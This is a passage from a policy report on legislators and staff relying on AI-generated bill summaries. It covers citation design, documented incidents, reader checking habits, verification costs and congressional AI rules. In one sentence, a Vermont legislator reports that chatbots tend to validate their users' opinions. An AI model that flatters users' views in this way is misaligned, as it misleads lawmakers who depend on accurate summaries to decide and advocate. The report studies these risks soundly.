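Legal training data is more promising for teaching models when to refuse. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, trained grading models to score legal answers higher when the supplied passages support them, and to score a refusal higher when the passages are insufficient. The graders' accuracy in choosing the better of two answers rose by up to 25.6 points. Graders trained mainly on criminal law from Victoria, Australia, gained 16.2 points on questions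 about US housing statutes. These gains are in grading, and a developer would still have to use the graders to train a model that writes answers.

Training examples of insufficient evidence have to be realistic. *GRACE* (2026) warns that if they contain only unrelated passages, a model learns to spot that superficial difference. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained models to refuse when a search had missed the evidence, without a significant loss of accuracy on other questions, but leaves open how to handle passages that are only partly relevant. For bills, useful training examples would include a rule without its definition or effective date.

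### What a design for bills would add

Researchers have tested several of the parts below on enacted law, but this section's claims about how they would work together on pending bills are inferences, not test results.

One design stores each chunk of text with the definitions it depends on and links to every provision that refers to it. STARA, the Stanford system that did much better than two commercial tools on state statutes, adds definitions and cross-references this way. Splitting the text at section boundaries is a smaller improvement. Li and colleagues' system for Chinese law combined it with other changes and beat existing systems by only 1.3% to 5.6%.

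One design would use software to apply the bill's edits to existing law and give the model the old and new text side by side. The House already produces such comparisons. The House Natural Resources Committee's *Comparative Print* for H.R. 8658 shows deleted words struck through and new ones in underlined italics. It carries a notice that it was generated by computer and "has not been reviewed for accuracy". According to the Office of the Clerk, the House's comparison software combines bill text from the Government Publishing Office with statute data obtained by working with two other House offices. A similar tool would have to keep both up to date.

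The rebuilt text needs a strict test. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026), a study of software that converts bills into labeled text, requires every inserted or deleted passage to match exactly, because "a struck word left standing" can change a bill's effect. But its scoring ignores position, so the right words in the wrong place still pass.

**Every citation would carry a version stamp** giving the bill's version and date as well as the section, because one bill can have two texts in use at once. In April 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Comparative Print* (2026) showed the differences between H.R. 2289 as reported by a committee and a newer text from the Rules Committee.

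A correct section number doesn't show that a model used the right version of a law. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave 13 models questions on Thai law that depended on the text in force at an earlier date. When the models received the current text instead, they still cited the right sections, but their answers got worse on questions where an amendment had changed the rule. Versions can also differ by only a few lines. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes an amendment to a schedule of the UK's Localism Act that changed 4 lines out of 351.

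de Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, proposes storing a provision's identity separately from its successive texts. For a pending bill, "section 4" would be one entry, with the introduced text and the committee substitute as two dated versions of it.

For section 4 of the Rural Water bill, the model would receive this record:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | As introduced, with the date |
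| Bill text | Section 4, which replaces "may" with "shall" and "90 days" with "30 days" |
| Current law | "The Administrator may decide an application from a small system within 90 days." |
| Law as amended | "The Administrator shall decide an application from a small system within 30 days." |
| Definition | Section 2: a small system serves fewer than 3,300 people |
| Provisions that refer to section 4 | Section 9: effective 1 October 2027, subject to the availability of appropriations |

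This record gives a model the information it needs to tell the water manager that the bill sets no deadline for a town of 5,000. The next table shows how the design would handle five faulty claims and what could still go wrong.

| Faulty claim | What should stop it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline cited to section 14 | Stored positions, since the bill has no section 14 | The model cites a real section that is irrelevant. |
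| "Every application would get an answer within 30 days." | The definition in the record, and a check of each claim | The checker accepts partial support. |
| "The deadline would apply on enactment." | The link from section 9 to section 4 | A condition that applies to "this Act" names no section, so the software misses the link. |
| "The bill would give the Administrator 90 days." | The law as amended | The software applies an edit wrongly, and the summary repeats the error. |
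| "The deadline would be 30 days", after a substitute changes it to 60 | The version stamp, compared with the latest text | The committee has not yet published the substitute. |

Exact quotation creates a further difficulty because the official words of section 4 are an editing instruction that few readers could use. The amended sentence is much clearer, but it was generated by software, and no legislature has published it as law. A system that fills placeholders as ParliamentRAG does could quote either text exactly. If it quotes the amended sentence, it should label the sentence as a reconstruction and link to both section 4 and the current Act.

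The design would also need a separate check for omissions. The links in the record could partly provide one, since a program could use them to flag any summary that cites section 4 but not section 9. In a long bill, though, dozens of provisions may refer to the same section, and most may not matter to a short summary. Flagging them all would produce many false alarms, but using a model to choose among them could miss the condition about money.

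## When legislators and staff rely on a wrong summary

Both chambers of Congress let members and staff use Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). In December 2025, 150 member offices had licenses, according to the hearing record of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation (2026), so most of this use is less than a year old.

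House offices also buy tools themselves. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan*, an analysis of congressional spending records, found about $71,000 of House spending on identifiable AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Most of the spending since the start of 2025 went to ChatGPT subscriptions. Copilot does not appear in any entry, so the figure leaves out the tool the House provides most widely.

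The share of state legislative staff who use AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures survey cited in McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*. A member of the conference's staff thought the true share was higher, because the survey counted only people willing to admit using AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) notes that politicians, too, rarely disclose their use of AI. The survey figures do not separate summarizing from other tasks.

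Rep. Keith Self's office built a tool that summarizes introduced bills, outlines parliamentary considerations, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement. The Committee on House Administration says the tool costs less than a dollar to run. The committee's chairman praised it but gave no figures for its accuracy. Staff of both parties in the Iowa House used a platform called Legible to analyze bills and track more than 2,000 of them. Several Kansas legislators said they had used chatbots to summarize a bill before a hearing or vote (Irwin, 2026, *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse*).

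State lawmakers and lobbyists also use AI to follow hearings they don't attend. They transcribe YouTube recordings, which lets them keep track of hundreds of bills in several committees and states (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). Members of the public can read machine-written reports of such meetings. One, Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), carries a notice that AI makes mistakes and refers readers to the full video. Few readers are likely to watch it, because that would use up the time the report saved them.

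### How one wrong sentence travels

A summary is usually the first in a series of documents. The table shows how one wrong sentence about the Rural Water bill moves through a hypothetical congressional office.

| Document | Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's summary | "The bill requires an answer to every application within 30 days [section 4]." | The limit to small systems, the start date and the condition about money are missing. |
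| The member's briefing | "Every town would get an answer in 30 days." | The citation is gone. |
| A question to a witness | "Why does your agency object to answering every town within 30 days?" | The claim has become a premise. |
| A letter to the water manager | "Under this bill, your town would have its answer within 30 days." | The claim has become a promise to one town. |
| A floor statement | "We are guaranteeing every town an answer within 30 days." | The claim has become a statement of what the bill is for. |

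The aide who ran the tool could have opened section 4, but the member, the witness and the water manager receive the sentence without the citation. They would have no reason to check it unless they already suspected an error.

Legislative offices already use chatbots at several of these points. An aide told The Washington Post that one House subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. A hearing is a fairly good place to catch a mistake because a witness who knows the bill can reject a question's false premise, but a witness with only five minutes may simply answer. The record then contains an exchange that seems to confirm the false claim, and a later summary of the hearing could cite it.

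Members also pass summaries to one another. Vermont state representative Monique Priestley uses AI to condense long bills into a few clear sentences for colleagues whose support she wants, and to write explanations for constituents. She has another person look at her AI-assisted work. She also told McQue that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions, which is a problem for a legislator building a case for a bill. Sponsors are probably least likely to question errors that favor their bills.

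#### Public summaries of amendments

A House member deciding how to vote on an amendment may see only a sentence or two about it. The House Rules Committee published a list of amendments to the annual defense bill, H.R. 8800, with a summary of each and a note that the summaries were "derived from information provided by sponsors". A sponsor's office can therefore shape the summary that other members read.

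The rule for debating the bill leaves little time to discover a mistake. Each amendment "shall be considered as read", so its text need not be read aloud. The amendments at the top of the list get ten minutes of debate each. The committee chairman may also combine amendments and allow 40 minutes for the whole group.

Section 524 of the bill would remove a limit on how many cadets may receive alternative service obligations to pursue careers as professional athletes. An amendment by Rep. Chip Roy would strike section 524 and so preserve the limit, and the published description correctly includes this effect. A model that confused the effect of the amendment with that of the section might write that the amendment "removes the limit on cadets [section 524]". Members who relied on that summary would misunderstand what they were voting on, even though it cites the right section.

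#### Vote recommendations and legislative intent

A tool like the one in Self's office adds another step between the bill's text and the decision. If its advice on floor strategy depends on its own summary, a misreading of the bill could lead to bad advice. The misreading would also be harder for a staffer to notice, because the recommendation would depend on several judgments and may not correspond to any one passage.

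Some errors could matter years after the vote. Courts sometimes consult committee reports and floor statements when a law's wording is unclear, partly because members rely on such material themselves. TaxProf Blog discusses legal scholar George Yin's work on tax bills that consisted of snippets of amending text, which only a specialist could follow. Members used the committee reports to make decisions about those bills.

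If a committee report repeated a mistake from a machine-written summary, it might accurately reflect what members believed but misstate what they enacted. In the Rural Water bill, the definition in section 2 is clear enough that a court would have little reason to consult a floor statement about "every town". The risk of a court relying on such a mistake is greater where the bill's text is ambiguous. This risk is inferred, and there is no known case of it happening.

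### Whether readers open the citations

John McCullough, who heads the South Dakota Legislative Research Council, asked a chatbot about an obscure legislative question, and the answer cited a South Dakota law that doesn't exist. When he objected, the chatbot attributed the law to North Dakota, where it didn't exist either (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*). McCullough's office maintains the state's code, so he was unusually well placed to notice the error, but anyone with access to the code could have searched it and found that the law wasn't there.

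That search would not reveal the error in the citation to section 4 of the Rural Water bill, because the section exists and is on topic. The chance of catching the error therefore depends first on how many readers open citations.

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the reading of bills. In it, 24 people aged 18 to 24 used a system that answers questions about legislation with numbered citations, after the researchers showed them how to open a citation. They worked with two real measures, a New York law on automated hiring tools and a pending North Carolina bill on health chatbots. For each one, they read the text alone for three minutes, questioned the system for nine, and then explained it aloud without the system.

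Citations raised participants' trust but rarely led them to check anything. One participant assumed that the system was "pulling it correctly". Another described citations as a way to cross-check the sources, then added, "I have not checked the sources here." The researchers don't report how many citations people opened. They also didn't plant errors, and the answers they validated were sound, so the study can't show how often participants would have missed a false answer. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and one said they would want to choose their questions more carefully if their voice had more impact. Legislators might therefore be more careful.

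Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a larger experiment on general questions. In March 2024, they had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some saw links to web pages relevant to the answer, and others saw links taken at random from other participants' questions.

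Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. This count is generous because it includes any time a participant moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, even if they never read the source.

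When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citation (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). So a quick look was often enough to remove the extra trust an irrelevant link would otherwise add. A quick look would help much less with a link to section 4, because the address and the heading would both look right.

Smaller studies also suggest that many people rarely check sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students clicked on references at most about 12% of the time, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. In a survey about a company's AI tool for personnel questions, 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources shown (*AI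 Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, 2026). High stakes may encourage checking. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answer.

A rough calculation shows what such habits would mean for a bill summary. Suppose a summary has 20 citations, one of which doesn't support its sentence, and a reader opens two at random. The reader has a 10% chance of opening the bad one. If half of those who open it notice the problem, the chance of catching the error is 5%. Five independent readers would together have a chance of

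$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

The real chance for a colleague who sees only the briefing is lower still, because the briefing has no citations to open.

Asking again is another way to check a summary, but it can miss the same errors. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative who runs his draft bills through the chatbot Grok, told Hult that he looks for agreement among repeated answers. If nine out of ten are very similar, he concludes that the tool is working. This can expose errors that vary between attempts, but a tool that always retrieves section 4 and misses section 2 would give the same wrong answer all ten times.

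### The documented incidents

#### "Claude responded"

On June 24, 2026, a description of an amendment to the defense bill appeared on the House Rules Committee's website with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" in the middle. A staffer for Rep. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had pasted in part of a chatbot's output. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) records that the office's text was later corrected.

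Luna said that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, not to write the amendment. "Not a shocker," she wrote. "Most staff use it." She added that she had told her staff to double-check their work, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*. That headline contradicts her account, but the article gives no evidence that Claude wrote the amendment. In another post, reproduced by The Advocate (2026), Luna called the text "an AI summary of the bill that's also used for spellcheck". She later told The Washington Post that there was nothing illegal about her staffer "doing a summary". Her statements leave it unclear whether Claude wrote the summary or only corrected it.

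Luna also wrote that no legislation is ever drafted with AI, because the House's legislative counsel writes all bill text and isn't allowed to use AI. That claim is too broad, since an aide in another Republican office told the Post that he uses Copilot to write appropriations amendments.

The incident shows that machine-generated text reached a public record of Congress before anyone had read it carefully, but not that the description misstated the amendment. The garbled line also called the amendment identical to H.R. 100 of the previous Congress, and the Post doesn't report whether that was right. The incident became public because the line was visibly garbled, and a fluent description that misstated one of the amendment's conditions would have attracted no attention.

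#### Politico's report tool

Capitol AI Report-Builder, a tool Politico sold to subscribers of its professional service, generated policy reports from Politico's journalism. In June 2025, *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) described examples that employees had posted on a newsroom wall. When someone asked the tool what two fictional groups were lobbying Congress about, it generated a report with a cited claim that one of them, the "Basket Weavers Guild", was pressing for stronger consumer rights in a House privacy proposal. Another report referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

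The first example combined what looks like real reporting on a privacy proposal with a group that doesn't exist. Employees had deliberately asked about invented groups, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary questions produced false reports. But an aide could accidentally ask a similar question, such as what a group said at a hearing where it never testified. The second example didn't depend on a trick question. Politico said the tool was still a test version, compared it to a search engine, and corrected some of the errors.

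The employees' union took the company to arbitration over this tool and another that posted live summaries of political events. According to the union, the arbitrator found that the reports cited journalists' articles but had no editorial review, and that Politico left factual errors in the live summaries uncorrected (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). Politico's leaders said they respected the decision. The company later agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the live summaries, according to the union press release *VICTORY* (NewsGuild, 2026).

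The union was a party to the dispute, and its case rested on a contract that required notice, bargaining and human oversight. The withdrawal therefore doesn't establish an error rate. The examples do show that a professional audience could buy false policy reports with citations, although no subscriber has publicly reported acting on one.

#### Drafts sent to the House's lawyers

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bill text, has received drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. A person who had advised the office told Politico that it spends more time fixing such drafts than it would writing them from scratch. The Next Web's summary of Politico's report lists wrong references to existing statutes among the errors.

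These errors concern drafting, not summaries, and the account depends heavily on anonymous sources. Still, it suggests that draft bills are better protected from errors than amendment summaries are. Draft bills go to an office that had 78 attorneys in 2025, who can correct a wrong section number before members see it. Amendment summaries have no comparable team checking them and can go from the sponsor's office to the public list.

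#### False evidence in the Australian Senate

In 2023, a group of academics sent an Australian Senate inquiry a submission containing false, chatbot-generated allegations against consulting firms. Even a faithful summary of the submission would have repeated the allegations. The case shows that a legislature's own record can contain false claims generated by a model under the names of credible witnesses, though it doesn't show a legislator being misled by a summary.

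#### A floor speech, and no known vote

The closest case to a legislator relying on a machine-written summary is from South Dakota. In February 2026, Rep. Al Novstrup spoke in the state House for a bill to widen access to ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine, two drugs that some people promote against COVID-19. He said he wasn't qualified to judge the question, then read aloud parts of a summary that Google's Gemini had generated from a search on off-label prescriptions. Novstrup offered the summary to members as a reason to support the bill, but Hult doesn't report that it was wrong or that it changed anyone's vote.

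Nobody has publicly identified a vote or law whose outcome depended on a mistaken machine-written summary. Politico reported that no bill voted on in either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written, but that covers only drafting. The New Republic reports that an Arizona legislator used AI to help draft a law on deepfakes, but it mentions no error in the law.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. To prove one, an investigator would need the summary that the member read, the text it misstated, and some sign that the member would otherwise have voted differently. Offices rarely keep or publish such summaries, and one House staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it. Votes have many causes, including party loyalty, so a wrong summary may often change what a member says about a bill without changing the vote.

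### When a flawed summary is better than none

Most legislators can't read every bill. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026. At ten minutes a bill, reading them all would have taken almost 19 hours. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who reads testimony herself and distrusts chatbots, told Irwin that many people were turning to chatbots because they "have no other choice". She blamed the pace of the session and argued that the legislature already has staff to write summaries.

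Many legislators have few staff or none. Vermont's members have no offices or paid staff, and South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any state. Congress has far more help, yet thousands of its bills have no official summary. A tool like Self's costs less than a dollar a run, so it could draft summaries of all 15,000 bills of the current Congress for under $15,000. Checking the drafts would cost more. In the CRS trial, fewer than 3% of drafts met CRS standards.

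Human work is also imperfect. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," the law professor Ryan Calo told McQue, and AI might improve on some of them. TaxProf Blog points out that congressional staff missed fine distinctions in tax law long before chatbots existed. Without a summary, someone may rely on the sponsor's press release or a lobbyist's account, either of which can deliberately omit an inconvenient condition.

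Whether a flawed summary is worth having depends on what the reader would do without it and what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a summary is sound, *B* the benefit of a sound summary compared with having none, and *H* the harm of a wrong one. The summary is worth having on average if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{B} < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If nine in ten summaries are sound, readers are better off with summaries than without them as long as a wrong one does less than nine times as much harm as a sound one does good. If only half are sound, readers are better off only if a wrong one does less harm than a sound one does good.

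This is a reason to use summaries for deciding what to read. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota senator and lawyer, had two days to find out how other states treat people who fail to report a suicide threat. She used chatbot summaries to work out where to look, and her research helped a colleague amend his bill. A wrong lead in such a search only wastes some time, as long as someone then reads the statute.

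A wrong summary can be worse than no summary when people read it instead of the text. Without a summary of the Rural Water bill, the office of the water manager's representative might reply that it didn't know whether the town would qualify. With a wrong one, the office could promise an answer within 30 days, and the town might postpone repairs or apply for the wrong program.

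## Checking by staff and the rules of legislatures

An aide could have stopped the false promise to the water manager, but only by reading the existing Act and section 2 of the Rural Water bill as well as the cited section 4. Most rules governing AI in the US Congress call for human oversight in general terms, without specifying what a reviewer should read.

### What a check has to include

The aide should first compare the version and date on the summary with the latest text of the bill, because every later step depends on having the right version.

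The aide then opens each cited passage and reads all of it next to the claim. This exposes a citation to section 14, which doesn't exist, or one that wrongly gives section 2 as the source of the deadline. It also exposes the error in "every application", as long as the aide asks whose applications section 4 covers. To answer that, the aide has to go to section 12(c) of the existing Act and either apply the bill's edits by hand or find a comparative print.

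The aide next looks for provisions that limit the cited one. Section 12(c) refers to a "small system", and a search of the bill for that phrase finds the definition in section 2. A search for "section 4" finds the start date and the funding condition in section 9. Some conditions apply to "this Act" without naming a section, so the aide should also read the last few sections of the bill, which usually contain the effective dates and funding provisions.

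Checking a summary's citations does not reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, an aide has to go through the bill section by section and ask whether the absence of any section from the summary would mislead a reader. For a hearing, the aide has to read the question before each answer, check names against the witness list, and read each witness's testimony to the end in case the witness changed position.

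### A prototype for checking deposition summaries

Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a tool for this kind of checking. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial. Like a hearing, it consists of questions and answers, and its transcript can run to hundreds of pages. The tool is meant for legal professionals who assess a case early in a lawsuit. Lewis works for Nextpoint, which also supported the research with a gift.

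The tool first has a model extract facts from the transcript, each written as a sentence that makes sense on its own. Each fact includes the page and line numbers where its support begins and ends. A second model then compares the summary with this list and scores each fact 2 if the summary includes all of it, 1 if it includes part and 0 if it leaves the fact out. It also grades whether each citation is accurate, covers the claim and is sufficient to support it.

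The user can view two summaries side by side, with shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, or view a single summary between the transcript and a list of suggested corrections. Clicking a fact's citation opens the lines that support it. The user makes all the edits.

The same method would suit a bill because the list of facts comes from the source. Suppose the summary consists of one sentence, "The bill requires an answer to every application within 30 days [section 4]." The scores might look like this:

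| Fact from the bill and the existing Act | Score | What the summary lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Administrator would have to decide small systems' applications within 30 days. | 1 | The limit to small systems |
| A small system serves fewer than 3,300 people. | 0 | The whole fact |
| The change would take effect on 1 October 2027. | 0 | The whole fact |
| The change is subject to the availability of appropriations. | 0 | The whole fact |

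With the list, an aide would see three omissions without searching for them. But a model writes the list, so the aide would still miss a condition left out of both the list and the summary. The first fact also depends on the existing Act, so a tool that received only the bill could not have written it.

The citation grades could mislead a hurried user. In Farzi and colleagues' example, a summary describes a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony supports only the amount and doesn't mention life insurance. The tool grades that citation insufficient, but its other two grades, accurate and covered, are favorable.

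Nobody has shown that the tool improves checking. Farzi and colleagues set it up with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines, but didn't test it on users, so there are no figures for errors caught or time saved. They cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries and raised their trust. The time saving is encouraging, but the added trust is good only if the summaries deserved it.

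### How long checking takes

Measured times for checking citations come from other kinds of text. Guan's annotators took between 9 and 31 seconds to check each claim about news articles, depending on which system had written the summary. They didn't have to look up a definition a hundred pages away or apply an edit to another law.

Evidence on errors under time pressure is thinner. Farzi and colleagues write that fatigue and tight deadlines raise the risk of missing essential details, but they didn't measure the effect. CRS director Karen Donfried told Congress that when a deadline is too short for a fully cited memo, her staff may call the office and ask what the member most urgently needs to know (Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*). CRS then gives a shorter answer that it can still vouch for. Similarly,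 a congressional office without time to check all twenty claims in a summary could check five properly and delete the rest.

A rough estimate shows when checking a 20-claim summary saves time over reading the bill. It assumes that an aide:

- reads legislation at 150 words a minute;
- spends 5 minutes confirming the version;
- spends 2 minutes on each claim, including definitions and dates;
- skims the whole bill for omissions at 600 words a minute.

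These speeds are guesses. The quick check in the table involves only opening each citation, at Guan's slowest rate of 31 seconds per claim.

| Length of bill | Reading the bill | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 9,000 words | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 30,000 words | 200 minutes | 10 minutes | 95 minutes |

If each claim takes *m* minutes, the full check and the reading take equally long when the bill has

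$$L = 200\,(5 + 20m)$$

words. That is 5,000 words at one minute a claim and 13,000 at three. For a shorter bill, the aide would do better to read it. Both options take longer if the bill amends an existing statute, since the aide has to read that too.

A short bill may need only a five-claim summary. Checking that summary against a 3,000-word bill would take 20 minutes, as long as reading the bill itself. Even at that rate, checking summaries of the 113 bills that the Kansas House voted on in two days would take about 38 hours, which no member could do alone in that time.

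Sharing the checking would save much more time than doing it faster. If all 435 offices in the US House separately spent 50 minutes checking the same summary, they would use about 360 hours of staff time. One central office could check it once and publish the result. This is a strong argument for official summaries, whether a person or a model writes the first draft. But it assumes that most drafts need only small corrections. If a draft needs rewriting, the checker may save no time, a complaint already made about AI-written bills that reach the House's lawyers.

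### Rules in the US Congress

#### The House

The House has five general "guardrails" for AI, which appeared in early 2024 in a series of reports that began with the Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023). They call for human oversight, clear policies, testing, transparency and training. Human experts who can interpret what the AI produces must make the decisions that have a significant impact. Tools should be tested thoroughly before use and monitored afterward.

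The guardrail on disclosure is weaker, calling only for "considerations for disclosing" AI's part in legislative drafting or other significant tasks. In line with this guardrail, a footnote in the report discloses that an AI tool helped with clarity partway through and that people did the later reviews.

The committee kept the guardrails general so that offices could adapt them. As a result, the guardrails don't require links to sources or require reviewers to open them. A member who decided how to vote after reading only a summary and not the bill would satisfy the wording on human decisions.

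The Committee on House Administration then approved a formal AI policy in late August 2024, according to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use* (2024), and the committee's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) made it public on September 19. According to the committee's October report (Committee on House Administration, 2024), the policy defines permitted and prohibited uses, protects data and sets up a process for reviewing new tools, which includes a cybersecurity investigation and advice from senior staff. The committee also briefed the House's transcription vendors on the rules.

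These accounts of the policy mention neither source links nor a test of whether summaries are accurate. Offices need a security review because they handle confidential material, but a tool could pass that review and still wrongly cite section 4 for "every application".

The House's disclosure rules mostly concern lists of uses. The Committee on House Administration (2024) reported in December that it had required public disclosure of AI use cases. From such a list, the public can learn that an office summarizes documents with AI, but not which summaries a model wrote. The inventory kept by the House's Chief Administrative Officer, who runs its technology, is for internal use only. In February 2024, that officer stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus. Offices could still buy it themselves, and those that did no longer had to report on their use. The officer hoped this would encourage more of them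 to use it.

#### The Senate

The Senate authorized three chatbots in March 2026. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the full memo, which lists summarizing information among the routine tasks Copilot can help with. The memo refers staff to the Senate's AI policy and to the policies of their own offices. It doesn't mention human review, disclosure or citations.

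Its one warning relevant to accuracy is that Copilot Chat can't access Senate data unless the user includes it in the prompt. A staffer who pastes in one section of an unpublished draft shouldn't expect the tool to find definitions elsewhere in the draft.

*Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (Hemingway, 2026) describes AI oversight in more detail for the Senate, where Hemingway is Sergeant at Arms and her office runs the technology. The Senate issued its AI policy at the start of fiscal year 2026 and set up a board to oversee risk. In April, more than 40 reviews of further tools were in progress. The Senate also offers training, and its AI working group has more than 300 members from 78 offices. The testimony doesn't specify what a reviewer must find before approving a tool, or whether anyone tests the tools' summaries.

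#### The Congressional Research Service

CRS comes closest to a rule on citations. It requires summaries to meet the four standards it applied in its trial, and Donfried insists on a "highly skilled human in the loop", as FedScoop reports. Legis1 says people must review AI-generated analysis and confirm its sources. This could mean only checking that the sources exist, so the condition would be clearer if it required the cited passage to support the claim. CRS was still writing its principles for AI in June 2026.

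The Congressional Research Service is part of the Library of Congress, which in January 2024 barred its staff from using generative AI outside authorized pilots and experiments. In December 2023, House staff could use ChatGPT Plus only for research and evaluation, but the House has since allowed chatbots for routine work.

The table compares the rules as the public documents describe them.

| Rule | Human review | Disclosure | Citation support | Testing before use |
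|---|---|---|---|---|
| House guardrails, 2024 | Required for significant decisions | Offices should consider it | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| House AI policy, 2024 | Not specified | Inventory of uses | Not mentioned | Review of new tools, including cybersecurity |
| Senate memo, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Approval by the chief information officer |
| CRS's conditions, 2026 | Required | Not specified | Sources must be confirmed | Trial against four standards |

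### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that the amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval.

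The proposal wouldn't directly restrict summaries or completely ban AI from drafting. Krell told NPR that AI can be "incredibly helpful" in research and in compiling, comparing and summarizing laws, and lawmakers could keep using it for those tasks. She worries that a machine might take over the decision itself.

That line is hard to draw for a legislator who reads only a summary. If a member votes for a bill because a tool's summary makes it sound appealing, the member has cast the vote but knows only what the tool supplied. Krell's description suggests that this would be allowed, though the case would be less clear if the tool also recommended how to vote.

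A law would be invalid if someone determined that AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it, but Krell didn't explain who would determine this or how. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about what lawmakers can't use and who can't use it. The penalty could also discourage disclosure, since an office that admitted relying on AI might give opponents grounds to challenge the law. NPR doesn't report this objection, but it seems serious because researchers and voters already know little about how legislators use these tools.

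Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that legislators who rely too heavily on AI may stop thinking problems through. But he also notes that staff and lobbyists already write much of the text that legislators introduce, and that AI might reduce some human mistakes and prejudices.

### Training first or testing first

Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, wants Congress to widen access to AI tools and teach people to use them. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, she asked House appropriators for $1 million to set up an office that would start with six staff and offer training and practical help. She reports that staff in every training she has given on Capitol Hill feel behind and unsure of what the rules allow. Approval of a new tool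 can take more than a year, and she proposes a faster route for low-risk tools.

Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, is more cautious. Wilson reports that Newlen told appropriators in March 2026 that CRS couldn't accept a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replies that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that expensive tools will sit unused while CRS waits for one that does. First Branch Forecast also considers CRS too risk-averse, though it wants CRS's experts to check AI-generated answers before they reach Congress.

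The two sides disagree less about testing than this suggests. They disagree mainly about how well a tool must perform to pass. Wilson also asked for $650,000 so that eight support agencies, including CRS, could try out AI tools. Each agency would compare at least two platforms, and the staff who do the work would lead the trials.

Wilson is right that a pass mark of zero errors is unworkable. CRS publishes about 6,500 summaries a year. If each made ten claims and one claim in a thousand had a bad citation, 65 bad citations would reach Congress every year. CRS analysts presumably make some mistakes too. A better pass mark would be the analysts' error rate after review, which CRS could measure by having a second analyst check a sample of published summaries against the bills.

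Training staff to check summaries is a weak substitute for a test. *AI-Voyager* found that people rarely used citations to check anything, even after being shown how to open them. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna had told her staff to double-check their work, but "Claude responded" still appeared on a House website. Training may work better if it includes practice on summaries with planted errors, because staff would find out how many they miss.

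Newlen's standard makes more sense for what CRS publishes than for the drafts its analysts receive. An analyst can use a draft with three bad citations if finding them takes ten minutes, but not if it takes two hours. CRS plans to compare five commercial tools in fiscal 2027, and it could record how long analysts need to bring each draft up to standard, a figure neither side has now.
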